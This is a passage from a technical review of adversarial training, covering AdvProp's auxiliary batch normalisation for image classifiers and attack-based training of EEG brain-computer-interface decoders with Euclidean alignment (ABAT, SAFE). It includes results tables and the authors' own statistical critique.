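| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
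| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

B7 achieved almost all of its gain on clean images without separate normalisation. The auxiliary layers still lowered its corruption error from 56.0% to 52.9% and raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 40.4% to 44.7%. At ε = 6 they also made more difference on clean images, because accuracy with shared normalisation fell to 85.0%.

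The older experiments by Kurakin and colleagues had used ε up to 16 and a weaker network. Xie and colleagues argued that a milder attack moves features less, and that a stronger network can learn one representation for both clean and adversarial images. To check this, they classified clean images through the auxiliary layers of networks trained with AdvProp. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 but only 1.9 for B7. They took this to mean that the mismatch between clean and adversarial images shrinks as networks grow.

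Size cannot fully explain this, though, because ResNet-200 is a large network and still lost 1.4 points with shared normalisation. Xie and colleagues suggested that the design of the network also matters but did not investigate further.

### Separate statistics or separate weights

AdvProp duplicates the whole normalisation layer, so clean and attacked images get separate values of γ and β as well as separate means and variances. Its success could therefore be due to the separate γ and β, the separate means and variances, or both.

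In the numerical example, separate scales and offsets can produce the same outputs as separate statistics. Let both groups share the mixture's mean of 1 and standard deviation of √2. With γ = √2 and β = 1, the layer outputs x for a clean feature. With γ = √2 and β = −1, it outputs x − 2 for an attacked feature. Separate statistics cannot replace separate scales and offsets in the same way, because with a common γ and β they always give the two groups the same mean and variance, even when a difference would be useful.

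Rebuffi and colleagues tested the effects of sharing normalisation statistics and sharing scales and offsets separately, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 4. When clean and attacked images shared all normalisation weights, the network's robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. With full duplication, as in AdvProp, the mode for attacked images kept a robust accuracy above 34%. A network with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets did equally well. They also tried two kinds of normalisation that process each image on its own and so cannot mix statistics across a batch. These also failed until clean and attacked images had separate scales and offsets, which suggests that mixed statistics were not the problem.

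Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, ran the comparison in both directions, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 8. The table shows clean accuracy using the mode for clean images, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack using the mode for attacked images. The fully shared network has only one mode.

| Kept separate for clean and attacked images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
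|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06% | 7.03% |
| Means and variances | 89.22% | 42.96% |
| Scales and offsets | 94.74% | 44.63% |
| Both | 94.91% | 46.19% |

Separate scales and offsets produced nearly all the improvement in clean accuracy. Separate statistics helped robustness at this ε but much less at ε = 16. PGD can greatly overstate robustness, since the fully shared network scored 49.75% under ten steps of PGD but 7.03% under AutoAttack.

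Zhang and colleagues also questioned the evidence for a large mismatch. Earlier plots compared the statistics of clean features computed with one set of scales and offsets against those of attacked features computed with another. When both kinds of image used the same scales and offsets, their statistics were close, and attacks shifted them no more than random noise of the same size did. This seems to conflict with the large effect that Awais and colleagues found, but their networks had not been trained on attacked images, and attacks may distort the features of such networks more.

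Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative account, in which the network has two tasks, classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks. It can share most of its weights between them but needs a few that are specific to each. Normalisation layers would then be a convenient place to keep those few weights, but not the only one.

Rebuffi and colleagues showed that few separate parameters are needed for clean and attacked images. A vision transformer processes an image as a list of vectors, one for each patch, plus a learned vector called the classification token. They trained ViT-B16 with one classification token for clean images and another for attacked images, and shared all other parameters. The second token added 768 parameters to 86 million. Clean accuracy rose from 82.64% to 83.56%, about as much as with separate normalisation. With a single token, training on the same mixture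 of images lowered clean accuracy from 82.64% to 82.37%. Giving attacked images a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 in the loss raised the two-token result to 83.76%.

The two-token method also improved clean accuracy on seven other datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, it rose from 94.63% to 97.07% at ε = 2. Transformers trained from scratch do poorly on small datasets, so they have more to gain from regularisation. With ε = 8, accuracy on two of the seven datasets fell below that of ordinary training.

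### Computing cost

AdvProp trains on both the clean image and its attacked copy, so with K attack steps it needs K + 2 times as much compute as ordinary training. With the default of five steps, it needs seven times as much.

Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), including two of AdvProp's creators, re-implemented the method on ResNet-50 in *Fast AdvProp*. With five attack steps, clean accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0%, in line with the original result. A single step reached 77.5% with three times the usual compute, but the five-step version did better on corrupted images. When they cut the number of epochs to match the compute of ordinary training, accuracy fell to 66.8% with five steps and 73.9% with one, both far below ordinary training. The five-step version's 0.8-point gain took seven times the usual compute, and the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain an ordinary network might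 have achieved with the same compute.

In a version that needs less compute, they attack only a fifth of the images, with one step at ε = 1, and use the same backward pass to compute the attack and update the weights. Each epoch then takes 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 times as much compute, so they reduced the number of epochs from 105 to 87 to compensate.

The first attempts failed because of a new kind of label leaking. The network used the same batch to build the attacks and to train on them, and batch normalisation let information pass between images. Training accuracy was 88.0% on attacked images but only 73.3% on clean ones, even though attacked images should be harder to classify. Shuffling the attacked images between processors before training stopped the leak.

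Using the same amount of compute as ordinary training, Fast AdvProp raised accuracy from 76.2% to 76.5% for ResNet-50 and from 78.3% to 78.6% for ResNet-152, but left ResNet-101 at 77.8%. Differences this small on 50,000 images could be due to chance. Fast AdvProp improved performance on corrupted images more consistently, reducing mean corruption error by 2.1 to 3.0 points in all three networks.

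### Easy examples and attacks on transformers

In *Easy Batch Normalization*, Asadulaev, Panfilov and Filchenkov (2022) reversed the attack so that each perturbation moved an image towards its correct class, then trained on these "easy" copies through auxiliary normalisation layers. If easy copies improved accuracy as much as adversarial ones, the gain would not depend on the perturbations being adversarial.

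A ResNet-18 trained with easy examples reached 93.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, compared with 93.62% for AdvProp. A ResNet-50 reached 94.62% and 94.55%, and the differences on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, were just as small. The comparison didn't include an ordinarily trained network, so it cannot show that either method raised accuracy. But the results suggest that any benefit of AdvProp on these small datasets may have little to do with making the images harder.

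Experiments on transformers point to another limit of the normalisation hypothesis, since a suitable attack can improve clean accuracy without separate weights. Herrmann and colleagues designed pyramid adversarial training for vision transformers, which perturbs images at several spatial scales. Rebuffi and colleagues report that a ViT-B16 trained this way, with every weight shared between clean and attacked images, reached 83.14% on clean ImageNet images, 0.5 points above their ordinary network. Accuracy rose to 83.62% when they combined the pyramid attack with two classification tokens, so separate weights can add to the gain.

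*RobustART* (2021) found that a scheme called half adversarial training raised clean accuracy for transformers and MLP-Mixers (image networks built from fully connected layers) but lowered it for convolutional networks.

Weak attacks can still lower clean accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues tried two one-step attacks at ε = 4, and clean accuracy fell to 81.31% and 81.00%, more than a percentage point below ordinary training. They suspected that the network had overfitted to the one-step attack, as networks trained with FGSM can at larger ε, and that this left the shared weights nothing useful to learn. Mei and colleagues had succeeded with a one-step attack at ε = 1.

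### Resistance to attacks

A network trained with AdvProp has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks when it uses its main normalisation layers, as it does once the auxiliary ones are removed. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the mode for clean images classified 94.91% of clean images correctly, but only 0.10% of images attacked with AutoAttack at ε = 8. Rebuffi and colleagues found the same in their transformer, whose clean mode scored 83.56% on clean ImageNet images and 0.01% under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 4.

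Asadulaev and colleagues reported much higher robustness for AdvProp, but their figures are hard to believe. Their ResNet-18 scored 77.85% under AutoAttack and 29.17% under PGD on CIFAR-10, with the same limit on perturbation length. AutoAttack is the harder test, so the score under it should normally be lower.

The mode for attacked images resists attacks but, as usual, is less accurate on clean images. In the transformer with two tokens, it scored 49.87% under PGD and 77.69% on clean images, the latter 5 points below the ordinary network. One set of shared weights thus supports both a more accurate classifier and a more robust one, but neither mode has both advantages.

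Rebuffi and colleagues built intermediate classifiers by averaging the clean and adversarial tokens. As they increased the adversarial token's share, clean accuracy fell and robustness rose smoothly. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks destroyed both. A blend of 90% clean token and 10% adversarial token had 83.69% accuracy on ImageNet. Across eight test sets, including ImageNet and several collections of corrupted, stylised or unusually hard images, it averaged 61.23%, against 55.84% for ordinary training.

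## EEG decoders trained on attacks after aligning the recordings

EEG signals have different statistics for each person and recording session, so their distributions are mismatched even without an attack. Chen and colleagues' alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT) first reduces this mismatch by rescaling the recordings, then trains decoders on attacks. ABAT raised clean accuracy, but on their four-class dataset most of EEGNet's gain came from the rescaling.

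### Why EEG is hard to decode

He and Wu (2018) explain in *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that EEG signals are very weak, which leads to a low signal-to-noise ratio and poor spatial resolution. Spatial detail matters for motor imagery, the task of decoding imagined movements, because the decoder has to work out where brain activity changed. When a person imagines moving a hand or a foot, brain rhythms change in strength over the part of the cortex involved.

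Training data are scarce because every trial takes several seconds of a volunteer's concentration. One widely used dataset has 200 trials per person. Another, BCI Competition IV 2a, which is the source of the four-class task described earlier, has recordings of nine people in two sessions each. *Cross-variability decoding for motor imagery EEG signals* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the six most popular motor imagery datasets, and even the largest has only 109 participants.

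Pooling data from many people does not easily solve the shortage. *Transfer learning for EEG-based BCIs* (2026) reports that signals from two people doing the same task may look completely different, because brains differ in anatomy and people differ in how they think. Wang and colleagues add that signals also vary between recording devices, and change from session to session even when the person, task and equipment stay the same. Developers therefore usually collect calibration trials from each new user, which is slow and tiresome for the user.

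*Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wu, 2025) gives an example of how badly a decoder can transfer to a new person. Wu trained EEGNet to distinguish imagined left-hand from right-hand movements using unprocessed trials from four people, then tested it on a fifth, repeating this for each of the five people. Its average accuracy was 49.33%, while guessing would give 50%.

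### Attacks on undefended decoders

Undefended EEG decoders are still easy to attack. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) trained two common networks on one session from each of the nine people in BCI Competition IV 2a and tested them on the other. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD from five random starting points. At ε = 0.005, EEGNet's accuracy fell from 57.39% to 22.83%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. ShallowConvNet's accuracy fell from 57.73% to 42.39%.

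The inputs had already been standardised, so ε = 0.005 is roughly half a percent of the signal's standard deviation. The linear arithmetic from earlier may explain why such a small change is enough. Each trial contained 22 channels and 4.5 seconds at 250 samples per second, or 24,750 numbers. With equal weights and uncorrelated inputs, an attack shifts a linear score by ε times the square root of the number of inputs, measured in standard deviations of the score. Here that is 0.005 × 157, or about 0.8. Real EEG samples are correlated and the networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide. But EEGNet behaved almost linearly over such small distances, since PGD lowered its accuracy only 0.06 points more than FGSM at ε = 0.001 and 0.93 points more at ε = 0.01.

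Rehman and Shafique also compressed the networks, as developers might do to run them on a small wearable device. Removing half of EEGNet's weights or storing them as 8-bit numbers barely changed its clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack stayed between 22% and 24%. With 70% of the weights removed, the network scored 25.96% on clean trials and 24.01% under attack. It lost only two points because it was already close to guessing. A small drop under attack is evidence of robustness only if clean accuracy is also reasonable.

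An attacker doesn't need the exact version of the network that runs on the device. Perturbations computed on the full EEGNet did 96.3% as much damage to the half-pruned version as a direct attack, and 99.4% as much to the 8-bit version. These attacks assume access to the digital signal after preprocessing, and Rehman and Shafique did not test interference with the electrodes.

### Adversarial training without alignment

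*Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared five defences based on adversarial training, using three large EEG datasets, three decoders and three attacks with full access to the model. Plain adversarial training was a promising defence, but the extra regularisation terms designed for images did not work well on EEG. *Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and Wu, 2023) is a further comparison.

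In both studies, making the decoders more robust reduced their accuracy. According to Chen and colleagues, the earlier work had found that defences taken directly from other fields reduced accuracy on clean EEG, which they considered a serious obstacle to using the defences in practice. Someone who types or steers a wheelchair through a decoder would notice the extra errors even if nobody ever attacked the device.

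### Euclidean alignment

He and Wu designed Euclidean alignment to let a decoder trained on some people work on others. It needs no labels and has no settings to tune. Each trial is represented as a matrix X, with a row for each electrode and a column for each time sample. He and Wu use the product XXᵀ as the trial's spatial covariance matrix, although a strict covariance would also divide by the number of samples, which changes only the overall scale. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ measure the power of the signal at each electrode, and the other entries measure how closely the signals at each pair of electrodes rise and fall together.

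For the n trials of one domain, which may be a person or a session, the method computes the average covariance matrix and uses it to transform every trial:

R̄ = (1/n) Σ XᵢXᵢᵀ

X̃ᵢ = R̄^(−1/2) Xᵢ

Here R̄^(−1/2) is the inverse of the matrix square root of R̄. Multiplying by it shrinks the directions in which the domain's signals are strong and stretches those in which they are weak. The average covariance of the transformed trials is

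(1/n) Σ X̃ᵢX̃ᵢᵀ = R̄^(−1/2) R̄ R̄^(−1/2) = I

where I is the identity matrix. Every channel now has the same average power, and on average the channels are uncorrelated. Single trials still deviate from this average, and their deviations carry the information about what the person imagined.

Suppose two people are recorded on two channels. Person A's average covariance is diag(4, 1), so their signal is stronger in channel 1, and person B's is diag(1, 4), so theirs is stronger in channel 2. Imagining a left-hand movement lowers the power in channel 1 by 40% and raises it in channel 2 by 40%. Imagining a right-hand movement does the opposite, and both movements are equally frequent. The table gives the power in channels 1 and 2.

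| Person and movement | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A, left | 2.4 and 1.4 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| A, right | 5.6 and 0.6 | 1.4 and 0.6 |
| B, left | 0.6 and 5.6 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| B, right | 1.4 and 2.4 | 1.4 and 0.6 |

Before alignment, which channel is stronger depends on the person and not on the movement, so a decoder that only compares the two channels can't identify the movement. No threshold on the ratio of the two powers classifies more than three of the four rows correctly. Alignment halves the signal in channel 1 for person A and in channel 2 for person B, which divides the power in those channels by four. The stronger channel then identifies the movement for both people.

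Each domain needs its own transformation. The average of diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4) is diag(2.5, 2.5), so a single rescaling computed from the pooled data would scale both channels equally and leave the domains mismatched.

Alignment loses no information from the recording because R̄^(−1/2) is invertible. For one person in one session, it only changes the coordinates, and a decoder that learns freely weighted combinations of channels could in principle undo it. Alignment helps when the training and test data have different average covariances.

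The method assumes that the domains have a similar mix of classes. If person A had imagined only right-hand movements, the average covariance would be diag(5.6, 0.6), and a typical aligned trial would have equal power in both channels, which removes the difference that the decoder needs. Laboratory experiments usually ask for each movement equally often, but people using a device freely may imagine some movements more often than others.

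### Accuracy gains from alignment alone

Wu, who helped invent the method, collected results for 13 kinds of brain-computer interface, from motor imagery to seizure detection. Alignment improved every result, by 1.8 to 28 percentage points. The results come from papers whose authors had chosen to use alignment, and the datasets and decoders vary, so the typical gain is hard to estimate from them.

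Wu quotes more specific evidence from two independent groups. Kostas and Rudzicz used alignment to raise a deep network's accuracy on four-class motor imagery from 61.53% to 70.44%. Junqueira and colleagues found that alignment improved mean accuracy for all their datasets and cross-subject models. With alignment, a network trained on all subjects' data needed 70% fewer iterations to match its accuracy without alignment, and was 4.33% more accurate when trained for equally long.

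Preprocessing also affects accuracy. In Wu's test with five people, EEGNet scored 48.00% on recordings that were aligned but not filtered, no better than guessing. When he kept only frequencies between 8 and 30 Hz and then aligned the trials, accuracy rose to 66.33%. He did not report EEGNet with filtering alone, so the gain can only be attributed to the two steps together. He did make that comparison for an older type of decoder that uses spatial filters and hand-designed features, and there alignment helped every time. The best version of that decoder reached 81.60% on the same five people without any labelled trials from the person being decoded, so a neural network is not always the better choice with so little data.

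### Alignment during live use

The formula for R̄ needs a whole set of trials, but a working device has to classify each trial as it arrives. The online version, incremental Euclidean alignment, keeps a running average. When the nth trial arrives, it computes

R̄ₙ = ((n − 1) R̄ₙ₋₁ + XₙXₙᵀ)/n

and aligns the new trial with R̄ₙ. It still needs no labels, and the device has to store only one small matrix and a count.

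However, alignment works less well on the first trials of a session. After one trial, the running average is that trial's own covariance, so the aligned trial's covariance is the identity matrix, whatever the person imagined. This removes all differences in power between channels and leaves only the timing of the signals to tell the commands apart. In the two-channel example, one left-hand and one right-hand trial would bring the average to the correct value. Real trials are noisy, so the average takes longer to settle, and a run of identical commands at the start would delay it further.

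### Attacking the aligned trials

Chen and colleagues put alignment in front of ordinary adversarial training:

1. Align the trials of each domain with that domain's own average covariance.
2. Attack the current network on the aligned trials with FGSM or PGD.
3. Update the weights on the attacked trials, with their original labels.
4. At test time, align the new trials in the same way before classifying them.

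Step 3 trains only on attacked trials. Its objective is therefore the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, with no separate loss on clean trials, so a gain in clean accuracy is more surprising.

Because ε is a multiple of the signal's standard deviation, it specifies the same relative change even after alignment rescales the signal. After alignment, the squares of a channel's samples in a trial add up to 1 on average. With 1,000 samples per channel, a typical sample has a magnitude of about √(1/1000), or 0.03, however strong the original signal was. An ε of 0.05 allows every sample to change by 5% of a standard deviation. Rehman and Shafique brought EEGNet's accuracy below chance with changes of about a tenth of that relative size.

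They tested the method on five datasets with three convolutional networks: EEGNet, ShallowCNN and DeepCNN. The datasets covered motor imagery and event-related potentials, the brief responses to a stimulus that P300 spellers detect. In the main experiments, they trained each decoder on one part of a person's recordings and tested it on a later block or session from the same person. Alignment therefore had to correct for drift within a person. He and Wu had designed it to correct for differences between people, which is harder.

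### How much the attacks add

EEGNet's results on the four-class dataset separate the effects of alignment and adversarial training. The table shows clean accuracy.

| | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Without alignment | 60.8% | 56.0% |
| With alignment | 69.8% | 73.3% |

The full method beat ordinary training by 12.5 points. Alignment alone accounted for 9.0 of them, close to the gain Kostas and Rudzicz found with a different network, and training on attacks added the other 3.5. A developer who cares only about clean accuracy could get nearly three quarters of the improvement without computing any attacks.

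Training on attacks lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on unaligned trials, in line with the earlier EEG benchmarks, but raised it by 3.5 points on aligned ones. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that alignment reduces the differences between domains and adversarial training then makes the decision boundary more robust. That fits the two-channel example. If the decoder's boundary is in the wrong place for a new session, keeping a margin around the old session's trials will not correct it. Once alignment makes the sessions overlap, a margin learned in one can help in the other.

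The results also depend on ε. With attacks of ε = 0.05, EEGNet reached 67.5% on the same dataset, which is 6.7 points better than ordinary training on unaligned trials but 2.3 points worse than alignment alone. The paper's text claims gains at every perturbation size, but here that is true only relative to ordinary training on unaligned trials. Larger networks did best with larger ε, much as the larger EfficientNets did with AdvProp. EEGNet is so small that it has little spare capacity for fitting strongly attacked trials.

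Alignment is not always necessary, either. On event-related potentials, training with small attacks but no alignment raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 85.9%. The gain is small and could be due to chance, but it suggests that mild attacks can regularise an EEG decoder on their own.

Chen and colleagues report that the combined method was also effective for classifiers that had already been trained, and for online classification across sessions, where the decoder receives the new session trial by trial and has to use incremental alignment. Both settings are closer to real use, since a new user rarely starts with an untrained decoder or has a complete session available in advance.

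### Chance and the choice of ε

The figures are averages over three training runs. Chen and colleagues don't describe a validation set for choosing ε or a test of statistical significance. They report results for each perturbation size, including those that worked less well, but quoting the best result, such as the 73.3%, means choosing ε by its accuracy on the test data.

Choosing ε this way inflates the result somewhat. If three settings were equally good and each measured accuracy had an independent random error of 1 point, the best of the three would look 0.85 points too high on average. The real errors are probably less independent, because all settings share the same test trials, and this would reduce the bias. The bias could explain part of the 3.5-point gain from the attacks, but probably not all of it. It hardly affects the 9.0-point gain from alignment, which has no ε to choose.

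The small number of people is a greater source of doubt. Three training runs average out the randomness of training, but all three use the same nine people. For a standard paired test to find a 3.5-point average gain significant at the 5% level, the nine people's gains would need a standard deviation below about 4.6 points. For the 9.0-point gain from alignment, the limit is about 11.7 points. EEG decoders' accuracy varies a great deal between people. In Wu's test with filtering and alignment, for example, it was 91.50% for one person and 59.50% for another. Individual gains may vary less than individual accuracies, but the nine-person average doesn't show whether they do. Rehman and Shafique, with the same nine people, averaged each person's training runs first and then compared the nine pairs of results, which is the appropriate test.

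### The same ε before and after alignment

ABAT computes its attacks on aligned trials, which changes how far a given ε lets an attacker move the original signal. In the two-channel example, person A's signal has standard deviations of 2 and 1 in the two channels, and about 1.58 over both together. Before alignment, ε = 0.05 lets an attacker move each channel by up to 0.05 × 1.58 = 0.079. After alignment, the attacker can move each channel by up to 5% of its own standard deviation, so the limit rises to 0.10 in the first channel and falls to 0.05 in the second.

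Correlation between channels has a larger effect. Neighbouring electrodes record much the same activity because the signal blurs on its way through the skull. Take two channels with a standard deviation of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The difference between them, which may reveal where the activity is, has a standard deviation of only 0.45. With ε = 0.05, an attacker can raise one channel and lower the other, which changes the difference by 0.10, or 22% of its standard deviation. Alignment removes the correlation and raises the standard deviation of the difference to 1.41, so the same attack changes the difference by only 7% of its standard deviation.

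For this pair of channels, an attack at the same ε is about three times weaker after alignment in a direction that may matter most to the decoder, and somewhat stronger in the direction in which both channels move together. Comparing robust accuracies with and without alignment at equal ε therefore means comparing them under unequal attacks on the original EEG. This probably makes alignment look better than it is whenever the decoder relies on small differences between electrodes. A fairer test would set one limit on the change to the recorded voltages and compute the attack through the alignment step, so that the same set of perturbed recordings is allowed for every decoder.

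This also suggests a second explanation for the clean accuracy results. In the logistic regression example, adversarial training removed the weights on inputs whose association with the label was smaller than ε. On unaligned EEG, it may also remove the weights on weak but informative differences between electrodes, which would lower accuracy. Alignment enlarges those differences relative to ε, so training can keep them. Part of the benefit would then come from a better-shaped attack rather than from the closer match between sessions. The gain from small attacks on unaligned event-related potentials fits this explanation but does not prove it. Researchers could test it by training on unaligned trials with perturbations computed in aligned coordinates and mapped back to the original channels. If clean accuracy rose even though the decoder's inputs were not aligned, the shape of the attack would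 be responsible.

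## Other attack-based training for EEG decoders

ABAT's main experiments trained and tested each decoder on the same person. Decoding is harder for a new user who has supplied no labelled trials, and privacy rules may stop developers from pooling training recordings from different people. *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026), short for "secure and accurate federated learning", addressed both problems with a method that also trains on attacks. It had higher average clean accuracy than 14 other methods on each of five datasets, but nearly all of that gain came from how it normalises features.

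### Training without pooling recordings

In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains a copy of the network on its own data and shares only the resulting weights. Each client in SAFE is one person, and training takes 100 rounds:

1. A central server picks half of the clients at random and sends them the current weights.
2. Each of these clients trains for two epochs on its own aligned trials.
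3. The server averages the returned weights, counting clients with more trials more heavily.

The recordings never leave the client. Jia and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct them from the shared weights.

The clients' training has three special parts, and the first is batch-specific normalisation. At test time, SAFE uses the mean and variance of the current batch instead of stored averages, so it rescales a new person's features using that person's statistics. Each client also keeps its own scales and offsets, γ and β, until the server combines them into the finished decoder. The idea comes from FedBS, an earlier federated decoder that did not address attacks.

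SAFE needs no calibration session, but it uses the new person's unlabelled trials for normalisation and Euclidean alignment. The test batches contained eight trials, so a live device would have to collect several trials before it could follow the same procedure.

The second part is adversarial training, in which each client attacks its own trials with FGSM, using a perturbation of 0.03 times the signal's standard deviation, and trains only on the attacked versions. Jia and colleagues chose FGSM over PGD because clients may have little computing power.

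The third part, adversarial weight perturbation, attacks the network's weights. Let θₗ be the weights of layer l and νₗ a change to them. With L as the average loss on the attacked trials, the objective is

minimise over θ: max over ν of L(θ + ν), with ‖νₗ‖ ≤ ξ‖θₗ‖ for every layer

SAFE sets ξ to 0.01, so the perturbation of each layer can be at most 1% as long as the layer's weight vector. A single step approximates the worst perturbation, much as FGSM does for inputs. If gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights, then

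νₗ = ξ‖θₗ‖ · gₗ/‖gₗ‖

and the update, with learning rate η, is

θ ← (θ + ν) − η∇L(θ + ν) − ν

The two ν terms cancel. The client moves to nearby weights where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there, then returns to its original weights and applies that gradient. Including the FGSM step, each update needs about three gradient computations instead of one.

In a linear classifier with score w·x, attacks on the weights and on the input can have the same effect on a single example. The worst change to w of length ξ‖w‖ lowers the score by ξ‖w‖‖x‖, and so does the worst change to x of length ξ‖x‖. But an input attack perturbs each trial separately, while a weight attack applies one perturbation to the whole batch, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many trials share.

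### Accuracy on people outside the training set

Jia and colleagues compared SAFE with 14 other methods, testing on each person in turn after training on all the others, with five random seeds. Every method used EEGNet and Euclidean alignment. Seven of the other methods pooled the recordings. These were ordinary training, adversarial training and five methods designed to generalise across domains. The remaining seven were federated, including FedAvg, the standard algorithm that SAFE builds on.

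The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. It matters for the two datasets of event-related potentials, where non-targets outnumber targets five to one. A decoder that always predicted "non-target" would be right 83% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The table gives clean balanced accuracy.

| Dataset | Pooled, ordinary | Pooled, adversarial | FedAvg | SAFE |
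|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements, 10 people | 38.85% | 29.27% | 35.53% | 41.86% |
| BCI Competition IV 2a, four movements, 9 people | 50.84% | 51.15% | 43.20% | 53.47% |
| Left or right hand, 14 people | 77.46% | 74.90% | 70.78% | 78.05% |
| Event-related potentials, 10 people | 80.77% | 79.19% | 77.15% | 81.62% |
| Event-related potentials, 8 patients | 70.84% | 69.55% | 70.78% | 71.45% |

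SAFE beat the best competing method by between 0.25 points (on the patient data) and 3.0 points (on the six-movement task). It beat FedAvg by much more on four of the five datasets.

The gain over ordinary pooled training varied widely between people. On BCI Competition IV 2a it averaged 2.6 points, but one person's accuracy rose from 42.40% to 62.99%, and without that person the average gain is 0.4 points. In paired t-tests on the published figures for each person, none of the five gains is significant at the 5% level. When all 51 people are combined, the average gain is 1.5 points, which is significant. Jia and colleagues did not try pooled training with batch-specific normalisation, so the results do not show that federated training itself is better.

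Pooled adversarial training, like ABAT, attacks aligned trials. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 9.6 points on four datasets and raised it by 0.3 points on the fifth. Alignment therefore does not guarantee that adversarial training will improve accuracy for people outside the training set.

### Separating normalisation from the attacks

Jia and colleagues tested every combination of SAFE's three parts on two datasets. "Attacked" is the average balanced accuracy under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, with perturbations of 0.01 to 0.05 standard deviations.

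| Parts used | Six movements, clean | Six movements, attacked | Event-related potentials (10 people), clean | Event-related potentials (10 people), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.53% | 10.28% | 77.15% | 67.04% |
| Normalisation | 42.27% | 12.94% | 81.23% | 70.95% |
| FGSM training | 26.11% | 20.27% | 79.19% | 72.62% |
| Weight perturbation | 35.59% | 13.95% | 80.16% | 70.43% |
| Normalisation and FGSM | 40.71% | 25.04% | 80.44% | 73.78% |
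| Normalisation and weights | 41.89% | 15.64% | 81.66% | 71.47% |
| FGSM and weights | 25.63% | 20.21% | 79.93% | 73.53% |
| All three | 41.86% | 27.75% | 81.62% | 75.11% |

In SAFE, normalisation alone raised clean accuracy by 6.7 points on the six-movement task and 4.1 on the event-related potentials. Adding FGSM training then lowered it by 1.6 and 0.8 points, and weight perturbation recovered about 1.2 points on each, so the two attacks together changed clean accuracy by only −0.4 and +0.4 points. They also raised accuracy under attack from 12.94% to 27.75% on the six-movement task, where guessing would score 16.7%.

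In Jia and colleagues' results, only FGSM training on the six-movement task significantly reduced clean accuracy, although they write that either attack alone did so. On the event-related potentials, FGSM training alone raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points and weight perturbation alone raised it by 3.0. Both apparently regularised a decoder that generalised poorly, and most of that benefit disappeared once normalisation had corrected for differences between people.

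These results only partly support the explanation offered for ABAT, that adversarial training helps once the domains match. On the six-movement task, better normalisation reduced the drop caused by FGSM training from 9.4 points to 1.6, which fits that explanation, but FGSM training still did not help. On the event-related potentials, better normalisation turned a gain from FGSM training into a small drop.

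SAFE also did well against RayS and Square Attack, which can only query the decoder. Its average balanced accuracy under these attacks was 41.32% on the six-movement task, only slightly below its clean accuracy. But normalisation alone reached 40.85%, even though attacks with access to the gradient reduced the same network's accuracy to 12.94% with smaller perturbations. The query attacks therefore missed damaging perturbations within the permitted size. One possible reason is that the decoder's output for each trial depends on the other seven trials in its batch, which could interfere with a search based on repeated queries.

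### Flat minima

Why might training against changes to the weights improve accuracy on new data? The usual answer concerns the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Near a minimum θ*, a shift of size s along a direction with curvature h changes the loss to

L(θ* + s) ≈ L(θ*) + ½hs²

Two minima can have the same training loss of 0.10 even if one is sharp (h = 100) and the other is flat (h = 1). Shifting the weights by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.60 at the sharp minimum but only to 0.105 at the flat one. New data produce a slightly different loss surface. If its minimum lies 0.1 away from the old one, the test loss is much lower for weights trained to the flat minimum. Minimising the worst loss near the current weights favours flat minima, because perturbing the weights raises the loss less there.

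Sharpness-aware minimisation applies the same idea to ordinary training. It trains on clean inputs and minimises the worst-case loss over small changes to the weights. Its standard form limits the length of the whole perturbation to a fixed value. The weight perturbation without FGSM training in the ablations is almost the same method, with a limit proportional to the size of each layer's weights instead.

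One objection to the flat-minimum argument applies to a fixed limit on weight changes but not to a relative one. Consider a network that computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x). It gives exactly the same outputs with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 as with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so both versions must generalise equally well. Adding 0.1 to w₂ changes the output by 10% in the first version and doubles it in the second. Sharpness measured with a fixed perturbation therefore depends on how the weights are scaled, and cannot by itself determine test accuracy. A relative limit avoids this problem because a 1% change to w₂ changes the output by 1% in both versions.

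Other doubts apply to relative limits too. A network that ignores its input can have a perfectly flat loss surface and still be useless, so flatness helps only when the training loss is also low. The argument also assumes that new data shift the loss surface slightly without changing its shape, which is less plausible for a new person's EEG than for more trials from the same person. And flat minima may accompany good generalisation without causing it.

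SAFE's ablations cannot settle the dispute because Jia and colleagues did not measure flatness or compare their perturbations with random ones of the same size. Federated training could also explain the 3.0-point gain on event-related potentials more specifically. The server averages the clients' weights into a network that no client has trained, and weights that tolerate small changes should lose less accuracy when averaged. Testing weight perturbation on pooled recordings would help separate this effect from a general benefit of flatness.

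### Calibration, augmentation and ensembles

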